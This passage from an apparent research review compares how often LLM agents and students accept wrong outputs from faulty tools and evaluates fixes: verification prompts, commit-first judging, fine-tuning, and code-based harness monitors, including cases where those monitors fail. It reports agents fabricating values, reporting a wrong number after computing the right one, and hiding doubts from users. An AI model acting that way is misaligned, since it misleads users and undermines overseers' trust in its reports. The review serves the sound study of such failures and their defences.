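The two studies use different measures. Students who re-entered a problem were counted as suspicious whatever they then answered, so more than 79 percent may have accepted the 60. A few may instead have entered some other wrong number, which would lower the figure. If Yang and colleagues had scored agents the same way, the agents' rates would have been lower, because nearly every model called the executor more often when its outputs were wrong. Tao and Yin found that agents still adopted wrong answers after checking when the fault persisted. On a common measure, the agents would therefore probably compare better with the students than they do in the table.

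The reversed signs have the opposite effect. The students' wrong answers to these two problems were always correctly positive, while half of the agents' errors had the wrong sign, which made them easier to reject. The rows with the sign preserved are therefore the fairer comparison.

The errors also differ in size. About 59 percent of the agents' small errors were probably below 15 percent, which makes them harder to spot than the students' errors. But a typical large error made the result about 11 times too large or too small, and only about 4 percent of the large errors were as small as 120 percent.

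The students had one subtraction and one division. The agents had six operations, including logarithms and powers, which few people could do without a calculator. Addition is the best match for the students' subtraction. Each number in the agents' sums was equally likely to be positive or negative, so about half of the sums were subtractions, although with up to three decimal places.

The agents solved 85.3 percent of their problems without the tool, but nobody knows how many students could have solved theirs unaided, so an override rate can't be calculated for the students.

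The studies also differ in which cases they count. The students' rates leave out anyone who didn't use the calculator, whereas Yang and colleagues counted every run with the executor, even if the agent never called it. This matters for some models. GPT-OSS-20B received nothing from the executor in 52 of a separate set of 300 runs with correct outputs, so its adoption rate would be higher if it included only runs in which the agent saw a wrong number.

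Agents' adoption rates differed widely between models. For small errors that didn't change the sign, they ranged from 6.9 percent for Muse Glimmer to 88.2 percent for Qwen3 30B without reasoning. None of the 14 models had a rate between 47 and 65 percent, so the average of 56.3 percent doesn't describe any of them. Students probably varied too, but each saw only two to four wrong answers, too few to measure how often a particular student accepts them.

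### The case that agents do better

For addition and subtraction, the gap is too large for these differences to explain easily. Agents accepted 20.5 percent of small addition errors that kept the right sign, while 79 percent of students showed no suspicion of the wrong output of 60.

The students' unknown ability is unlikely to explain this gap. Suppose that only half of the calculator users could have worked out 1994 minus 1942 themselves, and that all the suspicious students were in that half. Out of 100 students, 50 would be capable, and 29 of those would not be suspicious. That is a rate of 58 percent, still nearly three times the agents' rate. The students' rate would fall to the agents' 20.5 percent only if about 27 percent of the students could do the subtraction.

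The comparison for division is rougher, but it also suggests that agents accept wrong outputs less often than people do. Agents accepted 36.6 percent of all small errors in division. Even if every error they accepted had kept its sign, they would have accepted only about three-quarters of the errors that kept their sign, whereas 93 percent of students showed no suspicion of 648.

Agents also seem better at catching wrong signs. About 52 percent of the students who used the calculator for −9 times −7 showed no suspicion of −63. Agents accepted 14.7 percent of small errors with a reversed sign, and the worst model accepted 43.8 percent. However, the agents had an easier task, because their wrong numbers also had the wrong digits.

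The word problems provide further support, since none of their errors reversed the sign. Seven models accepted 21.5 percent of the small errors on average, and the worst model accepted 36.4 percent. In bare arithmetic, the same seven accepted about 66 percent of small errors that kept the sign. The real-world wording may have helped the models notice errors, although the word problems also needed different operations.

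The evidence that agents err less often than people is much weaker for large errors. When the calculator displayed 114, 39 to 45 percent of students showed no suspicion, and the agents' rate for large errors with the right sign could be as high as 49 percent. The errors shown to the agents were also usually far bigger. On division, the agents still appear to do better, since 70 to 85 percent of students showed no suspicion.

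An agent that rejects a wrong number may still fail to find the right one. Yang and colleagues reran 100 of the arithmetic problems with strict limits on how much the model could write. Gemma 4 31B gave the executor's wrong number in 28 cases, a different wrong answer in 55, and the right answer in only 17. Its adoption rate was fairly low, but anyone who relied on it would have received a wrong answer in 83 of the 100 cases.

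Overall, the evidence suggests that agents do better on small errors in plain arithmetic than undergraduates who had little or nothing at stake. It doesn't show that agents would do better than an accountant checking an invoice.

### Do agents simply ignore their tools?

An agent could also have a low adoption rate because it ignores correct outputs. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models for this and related failings on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Some tasks required a tool that returned a value the model was unlikely to guess, so the agent had to use the output to succeed. The others offered the same tools, but the agent was supposed to answer without them.

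Soni distinguishes four failings: not calling a necessary tool, ignoring its result, inventing an output, and calling a tool unnecessarily. The best model avoided these failings 86.33 percent of the time. That figure combines several failings, so it doesn't show how often agents ignored a correct result. The separate categories are still useful because an agent that never calls a tool can have the same overall accuracy as one that calls it and ignores the result.

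The models also differed in when they used tools. The Llama 3.1 models tended to call a tool whether or not they needed one. On the tasks that required no tool, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which are about the same size, differed in accuracy by 89 percentage points. A model that calls tools unnecessarily has more chances to be misled by a faulty one.

But general distrust of the tool doesn't explain why the agents accepted so few wrong outputs in arithmetic. Muse Glimmer accepted only 4.9 percent of small errors, yet it answered every problem correctly when the executor worked and 93 percent without it. So it must have used the correct outputs on at least some of the problems it couldn't reliably solve alone. The students also rarely rejected correct outputs.

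### The case that agents do worse

Agents may have less excuse than people for accepting errors, even when they accept fewer. On problems they had solved without the tool, agents adopted 50.9 percent of the small errors that kept the right sign. Two Qwen models often wrote down the correct value and then reported the wrong one. In Kawada and Kellis's logic puzzles, most models adopted nearly all the wrong solutions they had rejected when asked only to judge them.

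People also give up answers they know or could work out, as the skilled estimators with a rigged calculator usually did. If half of LaCour and colleagues' calculator users could do the subtraction, at least 58 percent of that half showed no suspicion of the 60. So there is little reason to think that agents are worse than people in overriding their own answers. No study has recorded how often people think of the right answer while using a calculator and then enter the wrong one, so there is no human figure to compare with the Qwen models' behaviour.

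The claim that agents stay silent has better support, but how much depends on the size of the error. Only 3.3 percent of students reported suspicion at the end when their calculator added 15 percent, compared with 42 percent across the two studies when it added 120 percent. Agents included a warning in 1.6 percent of the final answers in which they accepted the executor's wrong number, with small and large errors combined. People seem more likely than agents to speak up about large errors, and about as unlikely to mention small ones.

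Even this comparison favours the students somewhat. They had a page that invited feedback, and the 42 percent includes students who had rejected the calculator's answers. The agents' instructions didn't ask for comments, although the agents could write anything before the line with the final answer. But an agent's user usually sees only the answer, so a doubt doesn't help the user unless the agent includes it there.

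*RITE* (2026) tests agents on online-shopping tasks, where silent errors cut their success rate to roughly half of what it was with correct outputs. People using Shaw and Nave's chatbot did no better, as they were less than half as accurate when it was wrong as when it was right. The tasks have little in common, so these results don't show that agents are either more or less robust than people.

### Do models trust machines more than people do?

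In experiments, people often trust algorithms less than human experts, and avoid betting on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. If language models learned this distrust from human writing, they might be wary of their tools. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, adapted two of these experiments to test whether language models behave the same way as people.

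In the first, eight models rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm for 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane and recommending music. On a scale of 1 to 100, every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. This is called stated trust because the models only report it.

The second experiment measured revealed trust, which is trust inferred from choices. The models saw ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. One had been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The models then bet $100 on one of them to make the next prediction. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that always picked the better predictor would have chosen the algorithm half the time.

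The models favoured the algorithm in all six tasks. They chose it 69.9 percent of the time for predicting students' performance. In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, they were significantly more likely to identify the better predictor when it was the algorithm. This bias disappeared when both predictors were labelled as algorithms, so the labels seem to have caused it.

These results come from models available in mid-2024. When Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models, the models rated humans and algorithms almost equally on average and were better at betting on the stronger predictor. They still leaned slightly towards the algorithm when betting, but the effect was of borderline significance. If anything, the newer models favoured algorithms more in their ratings than in their bets. The older models said they distrusted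 algorithms but deferred to them anyway, and that pattern may no longer be typical.

Models may also treat different machines differently. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models give more weight to human experts than to other language models. Bo and colleagues found that the older models they tested gave lower trust ratings to an "LLM agent" than to a plain algorithm. Neither result explains why agents accept so many wrong outputs from tools, including other models. One possible reason is that an agent with a tool usually has no human expert to prefer and must choose between the tool's answer and its own.

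Models' behavior can therefore differ from what they report, as the pilots' did in the engine-fire simulation. To find out whether an agent will accept a wrong number, developers should give it one rather than ask how much it trusts calculators.

### The case that the rates can't be compared

An acceptance rate depends on the situation as well as on who is judging the output. Agents accepted hardly any of the executor's wrong numbers when the same numbers came from the user, and students' suspicion varied widely with the problem and the size of the error. Either study could have produced a very different rate with other reasonable design choices, so a difference between their rates might be due more to the experiments than to how people and agents differ.

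Wang and Hu's results add to this concern. One of their models, Qwen 72B, ranked the combinations of subject and wording in nearly the same order as people did, but its rates differed from people's by 31 percentage points on average. So even if agents and students both accept more errors on harder problems, that isn't enough to predict one group's rate from the other's.

This argument is convincing for the averages, so the figures of 79 and 35.5 percent do not show that agents are less than half as gullible as people. The argument is less convincing for addition and subtraction, where the main known differences between the studies either favour the students or are too small to explain the gap. There is no good basis for ranking people and agents on large errors, search results or advice from other models.

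### A fair test

A fair test would give people and agents the same new problems and the same faulty calculator. It shouldn't reuse 1994 minus 1942, because the published study may be in the models' training data. The agent should call the calculator itself instead of being given the result in its prompt. The calculator should return only a number, and people and agents should get the same instructions on when to use it and the same space for comments.

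The researchers should first measure how often each participant gets matched problems right without the calculator. They should do this in a separate session, because asking for an answer immediately before showing the calculator's could make people more careful. They should also record confidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a consistently unhelpful model still persuaded people 61 percent of the time when they weren't confident in their own answer. The main test should give no feedback, because participants in those experiments also adjusted their reliance when they learned the correct answers.

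Most outputs should be correct. For example, each participant could solve 50 problems, with wrong outputs on 10. Eight of these could be off by 5, 15, 120 or 1,000 percent, with each error size used once in bare arithmetic and once in a word problem. The other two could have the right digits but the wrong sign. Different participants should get the errors on different problems, so that a large error doesn't always fall on an easy problem.

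A test has to score responses to correct outputs as well as wrong ones to distinguish good judgement from general distrust. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a change in how an AI presented its advice led people to follow correct advice more often, in 77.4 instead of 67.8 percent of cases. But they also overrode wrong advice less often, in 35.4 instead of 43.8 percent. They became more willing to agree with the AI, but no better at telling when it was right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise defines appropriate reliance as using good advice and rejecting bad advice.

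For each wrong output, the researchers should record separately whether the participant repeated the calculation, what final answer they gave, and whether they warned anyone. The final answer should be the main measure because it is the easiest to score consistently. When Kaynar and colleagues used two models to score the same runs, their scores agreed much more on whether an answer matched the truth (0.91) than on what kind of behaviour the agent had shown (0.58), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

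The test would need about 400 people and 400 runs of each model to have a good chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in one type of error, if the rates were near 50 percent. But 400 runs of one model are not equivalent to 400 different people, so the researchers should report each model separately and show where it falls in the range of human results. They should also compare override rates, using only the kinds of problems that the person or model can solve without the calculator.

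## Do the human countermeasures work for agents?

Instructions that copy human habits make agents accept fewer wrong outputs, but the reduction is usually small and varies a lot between models. Checks outside the model can work much better. The largest reduction came from ordinary code that tested each output and withheld the ones that failed.

### Warnings and checklists

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that its tool can be wrong. In their broken-calculator problems, Sun and colleagues warned the model that the tool sometimes gives incorrect answers and asked it to verify the output. With the simplest prompt, this warning raised average accuracy across the five models from 51 to 63 percent. GPT-3.5 gained the most, rising from 23 to 53 percent.

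The checklist of human rules of thumb also averaged 63 percent. When the models reasoned step by step, they averaged 63 percent without a warning, 78 percent with the disclaimer and 77 percent with the checklist. Both prompts imply that the calculator may be wrong, and that seems to have mattered more than the list of things to check. But when the models only had to accept or reject results, the smaller ones responded to warnings by rejecting many correct results.

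Newer agents have gained less from such prompts. When Kraishan added an instruction to check each tool result, two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed faults no more often. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested seven models with a tool that returned wrong counts. The agents reported a wrong count in 72.3 percent of runs with a checklist based on Sun and colleagues' work and 74.0 percent without it. The wrong counts looked normal, so agents using the checklist had few signs of error to find.

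### Instructions to compare, verify or disclose

Yang and colleagues tested three more specific instructions on six models. The first was to compare the output with the agent's own knowledge and any result it could work out independently. The second was to respond to a conflict with a substantially different check, not a repeat of the same code or search. The third was to disclose any conflict to the user and explain the agent's choice.

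| Instruction | Code executor: wrong outputs adopted | Code executor: accuracy with right outputs | Search: wrong outputs adopted | Search: accuracy with right outputs | Sub-agent: wrong outputs adopted | Sub-agent: accuracy with right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 99.8% | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 68.1% |
| Compare | 31.2% | 100.0% | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 63.7% |
| Verify | 30.4% | 99.9% | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 69.9% |
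| Disclose | 38.6% | 99.9% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 66.4% |

On the code executor, the instructions to compare and to verify each prevented nearly a quarter of the adoptions of wrong outputs, and neither reduced accuracy when the outputs were right. But the better instruction depended on the model. Comparing halved GPT-5.4 mini's adoption rate, from 48.8 to 23.7 percent, while verifying lowered it only to 41.3 percent. For GPT-5.4 nano, verifying nearly halved the rate and comparing did little. Neither instruction helped Gemma 4 31B or Muse Glimmer, which already accepted the fewest errors.

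Both instructions worked best where the models had the knowledge to check. The instruction to verify reduced the adoption rate from 21.6 to 8.0 percent on addition problems, but only from 66.6 to 58.7 percent on logarithms. The instruction to compare reduced the adoption of false claims about well-known novels from 33.0 to 11.4 percent. For claims about papers that appeared after the models' training, it changed the rate by only four percentage points.

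Almost all of the accuracy loss in search came from Qwen3 30B. When it was instructed to compare search results with its own knowledge, its accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7 to 71.5 percent. It also received altered results on only 204 of the 418 questions, compared with about 378 without the instruction, so it probably answered many questions from memory without a useful search. The other five models lost about 0.1 percentage points on average.

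The benefit in search was also smaller than the table suggests, because the instructions changed how often agents received altered results. On questions where agents received altered results both with and without the instruction, comparing lowered adoption by 5.3 points. When results were right, comparing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.3 points. Even if every avoided adoption became a right answer, comparing would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 38 percent of search results were wrong.

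The instruction to disclose conflicts is the closest equivalent to holding a person accountable, and it had the weakest effect on the code executor. Kaynar and colleagues tried a similar instruction, telling agents to report unavailable data and never to invent values. Fabricated answers fell from 17.3 to 13.7 percent of runs, and most of the drop came from cases where the tool returned an explicit error. The rate went from 38 to 40 percent when the tool returned only part of the data, a case where an agent can report the missing rows only if it notices them.

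Reliability labels had a modest effect too. Yang and colleagues attached labels to altered search results and told the agents to take them into account. A "low" label reduced adoption from 75.4 to 70.3 percent, and a reliability score of 0.10 reduced it to 71.5 percent. Agents that took that score literally would hardly ever have preferred the result to an answer they knew. Without the instruction to consider them, the labels made no clear difference. Using labels also requires someone to know which results are unreliable, and the experiment did not show what happens when a correct result gets a low label.

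Another remedy for people is to ask what a number stands for, but nobody seems to have made this an instruction for agents. Agents accepted fewer errors in word problems, where the numbers stand for something, than in bare arithmetic, but the two sets of problems also differed in other ways.

### Deciding before seeing the output

People follow wrong advice less often when they have to think before seeing it. A comparison by Yang and colleagues suggests that this might also help models, at least in arithmetic. The models adopted wrong numbers 40.2 percent of the time when the code executor supplied them, but 1.8 percent of the time when the user did.

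This doesn't necessarily mean that models trust tools more than users. The agents with a code executor had instructions to "use the tool to solve the problem", while the standard prompt for models without a tool was "Solve the problem yourself." The models that got the number from the user had no tool, so they probably had their own answer to compare with it.

When the user's number was right, they solved about 97 percent of the problems, compared with about 86 percent when they had neither a number nor a tool. They apparently used right numbers on problems they might otherwise have got wrong, and rejected almost all wrong numbers.

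Still, 97 percent is about three points lower than with a working code executor. Even if the agent answered correctly every time it avoided accepting a wrong output, this approach would improve accuracy only if the executor were wrong more than about 8 percent of the time, and most executors are wrong far less often.

Presenting a tool output as a user's claim also failed for search results and sub-agents' summaries, so it is not a general remedy. Agents adopted 77.4 percent of wrong search answers when the user supplied the results and 75.4 percent when they came from the search tool. For summaries, the corresponding rates were 36.7 and 39.0 percent. A model can redo a multiplication, but it can't work out who holds an office or the findings of a paper it hasn't read.

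*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested deciding first more directly, although its models read a tool's notes in the prompt instead of calling the tool. Each model judged whether a function, a short section of a program, contained a security flaw. It saw the function's code, along with notes from a program that analyses code without running it. Some notes were false assurances that the code performed a safety check, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing. The model could test these claims by reading the code.

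In the commit-first version, the model judged the code without the notes, then saw them and reconsidered. The prompt warned that the tool was sometimes wrong. It also told the model to change its first verdict only if a note it had confirmed in the code gave it a reason to.

When DeepSeek-chat saw false assurances, committing to an answer first raised its accuracy by only 5 percentage points, from 59 to about 64 percent. The gain was the same when it saw all of the tool's true notes. Both gains are uncertain because Liu and Gao did not repeat the test on new code or with a second model. By contrast, people using Buçinca and colleagues' designs did better when the advice was wrong but apparently worse when it was right.

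A 30-second wait was among the designs that helped people, and the closest equivalent for a model is reasoning in writing before it acts. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this reasoning, fabricated answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent of runs, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. However, Kraishan found that models with extended reasoning treated faults as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary versions from the same families. This measure would have missed doubts that appeared only in hidden reasoning.

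### Checking claims in a separate step

In Liu and Gao's study, DeepSeek-chat disputed notes containing false alarms in 80 percent of its answers, but disputed notes containing false assurances in only 28 percent. Six of seven models in a follow-up experiment also disputed false alarms more often. In four of the seven, false assurances lowered detection of flawed code by 13 to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy.

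This is probably because a false alarm leads the model to look for the supposedly missing check and find it, while a false assurance gives it no reason to look. A calculator's answer is more like an assurance, since it suggests that the work is done. This may be one reason agents seldom check it.

When checking the claims was its only task, in a separate call, DeepSeek-chat rejected 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms. It rejected only 2 percent of the true assurances, but 45 percent of the true warnings. Models showed a similar gap on Kawada and Kellis's logic puzzles, where they rejected wrong solutions when judging them and then adopted them when solving the puzzles.

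Liu and Gao therefore had the model check every note in one call and judge the code in another. The second call included the notes that passed the check and a list of those that the code contradicted. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and tested this method on 300 new pairs of flawed and repaired functions. With false assurances, DeepSeek-chat's accuracy rose from 54 to 66 percent, and its accuracy with relevant true notes did not change. Another model, Qwen-plus, improved from 78 to 84 percent with false assurances, but its detection of flawed code with true notes fell by 5 points. Both changes could be due to chance.

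Part of the 12-point gain for DeepSeek-chat may not carry over to other tools. False assurances had lowered its accuracy by only about 6 points in this test, so the separate check probably did more than reverse that loss. Each false assurance concerned the part of the code that the later repair changed, so a list of contradicted notes could have shown the model where the flaw was. A similar check on a calculator might help less, because learning that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal the right one.

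A simple instruction that presented each assurance as a claim to verify did even better in its first test, where DeepSeek-chat's accuracy with false assurances rose from 64 to 82 percent. It was the best of four methods that Liu and Gao compared on the same 83 functions. On new functions, accuracy rose only from 38 to 45 percent, which could be due to chance. Developers can easily try many prompts, and much of the best prompt's lead in a small comparison may be luck.

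### Practice with failures

For a model, the nearest equivalent of practising with failures is further training on faulty tool outputs. Yang and colleagues tried this with web search. One method trained three models to imitate successful runs, including 64 in which a Qwen model had resisted a wrong result. Another trained them on pairs of responses to the same wrong results, favouring the response that resisted. A third rewarded right answers, whether or not the search results were right.

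Only training on pairs lowered adoption in all three models. The rate fell from 83.1 to 78.4 percent in Qwen3 30B, but by only 1.4 points in GPT-OSS-20B and 1.1 points in Gemma 4 31B, and those two smaller drops could be due to chance. Rewarding right answers preserved accuracy but slightly raised adoption in two of the models.

Imitation sometimes made things worse. GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate rose from 68.8 to 78.6 percent, and its accuracy when results were right fell from 94.5 to 85.6 percent. All the examples came from a Qwen model and may have suited other models poorly. Yang and colleagues also trained Gemma 4 12B to match a teacher model's predictions. Gemma's accuracy when results were right fell from 93 percent to between 59 and 73 percent, and its adoption rate rose slightly.

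These results are weak evidence against practice in general, because the training sets were small and a model could answer correctly in the final test only if it had memorized the answer. Training can make a model less likely to accept a tool's output, but it can't easily supply every fact the model may need. Practice with a faulty code executor might work better, because models can often do the arithmetic themselves, but Yang and colleagues did not test it.

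They also tried changing the models' internal activity while the models worked, which has no human equivalent. On 100 arithmetic problems with small errors in the outputs, a mild change reduced Qwen3 30B's adoption rate from 58 to 45 percent and raised its accuracy from 23 to 29 percent. The strongest change reduced adoption to 3 percent, but accuracy fell to 2 percent. It also reduced accuracy from 100 to 10 percent when the outputs were correct. The mild change did not improve accuracy by a similar amount in the other two models.

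### A second checker outside the model

A second checker can be another model, ordinary code, or both. Kaynar and colleagues used a stronger model to supervise the agent and code to check its final answer. The code searched the tool outputs for the answer's main numbers and recalculated totals, averages and counts from the rows the agent had retrieved. If the numbers didn't match, the agent received a message and could revise its answer once.

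This monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 percent and cut fabricated answers from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. It also asked a model whether the answer addressed the right question. Without that step, 54.7 percent of answers were correct and 13.4 percent were fabricated. One of the four agents, Claude Haiku 4.5, fabricated fewer answers with the monitor, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

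Checking the final answer with code worked better than having a model judge it. In an early version, the supervising model decided whether an answer was fabricated. Its 118 rejections included 46 of wrong answers and 39 of right ones.

The monitor was much less effective against incomplete data, where fabricated answers fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. The supervising model started work only after an error had appeared, so the monitor never acted in 224 of these 324 runs. When it did recalculate, it used the same incomplete rows as the agent, much as the pairs in Skitka's flight simulator shared one aid.

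Dip and colleagues asked agents to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions, using a tool that could silently ignore one of the conditions. The harness, the code that runs an agent's tool calls, collected its own evidence by sending extra queries to test each count.

Suppose the catalogue has 120 liver samples, 30 of them from women. If the tool ignores the condition about sex, a query for liver samples from women returns 120 instead of 30. The harness then runs a second query for liver samples that are not from women, and the tool again returns 120 for the same reason. The two counts should add up to 120, but they add up to 240, so there must be an error.

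| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers with a faulty tool | Right answers with a working tool |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warn the agent and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The warnings alone had little effect, even though they came from a sound test. Agents reported lower confidence after a warning but usually gave the wrong count anyway. Adding permission to leave the question open helped much more, although the rate of wrong answers still ranged from 0 to 59 percent across models. The same permission without a check had almost no effect. The agents seem to have accepted many wrong counts partly because the task appeared to require a number, not because they were confident in it.

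Withholding the count worked for every model, including three versions of GPT-5.6, whose wrong answers fell from 70.2 to 0.5 percent. But the agents mostly replied that the count could not be determined instead of giving the correct one. The method also depends on a suitable test. On new types of fault, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1 to 24.5 percent.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a gentler method, in which code learns the usual relationships between tool calls and results and warns the agent when a result breaks them. Dip and colleagues found that the method left 72.2 percent of answers wrong, mainly because the learned rules flagged only 3.5 percent of the runs with faults.

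### Recording an estimate before the call

A harness could also enforce the old human habit of estimating an answer before calculating it. Sun and colleagues suggested that a model could answer first and compare its answer with the tool's in a second call, but they left this to future work. In the version below, ordinary code makes the comparison instead. This version is an inference from the results above, since no published experiment seems to have tested it.

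1. The agent records an estimate before the calculation. For 6,766 ÷ 12, it might record 560.
2. The harness runs the calculation but holds back the result. Suppose the tool returns 648.
3. Code compares the signs and divides the larger number by the smaller. Here 648 ÷ 560 is about 1.16, which exceeds a tolerance of 10 percent.
4. The harness runs a different check with another program. Multiplying 648 by 12 doesn't give 6,766, so the harness withholds the result.

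The agent has to record its estimate before it sees the tool's result so that it can't adjust the estimate to fit. Code should compare the two because agents often defer to the tool even when they have the right answer.

A mismatch should lead only to another check, because the estimate itself may be wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, found a similar trade-off in code that checks an agent's commands before they run. Two exact checks caught half of the invalid commands and blocked no valid ones. Adding a check against an incomplete list of permitted options raised the share caught to 95.8 percent but also flagged 10 percent of the valid commands.

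The tolerance determines which errors the method misses. The table applies three tolerances to the small errors in Yang and colleagues' experiment, assuming the agent's estimates are exactly right. Half of those errors reversed the sign.

| Tolerance | Small errors missed when the sign is right | All small errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 70% | 35% |

A narrow tolerance causes more unnecessary checks. Suppose a tool makes errors of this kind in 1 percent of 10,000 calculations, and 5 percent of the agent's estimates are off by more than 10 percent. With a 10 percent tolerance, the code would flag about 75 of the 100 wrong results and 495 correct ones. About seven in eight of the checks would be unnecessary, but each would take only another short calculation.

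The method would not help when the agent has no basis for an estimate. For example, Kaynar and colleagues' agent that added up only half of the revenue rows could not have known what the full total should be. The method would also miss a correct amount attached to the wrong store.

An estimate can also repeat the agent's mistake. In the tuition problem, an agent that confused classes with credit hours would divide by the wrong number in both the estimate and the calculation, so the code would accept the wrong answer.
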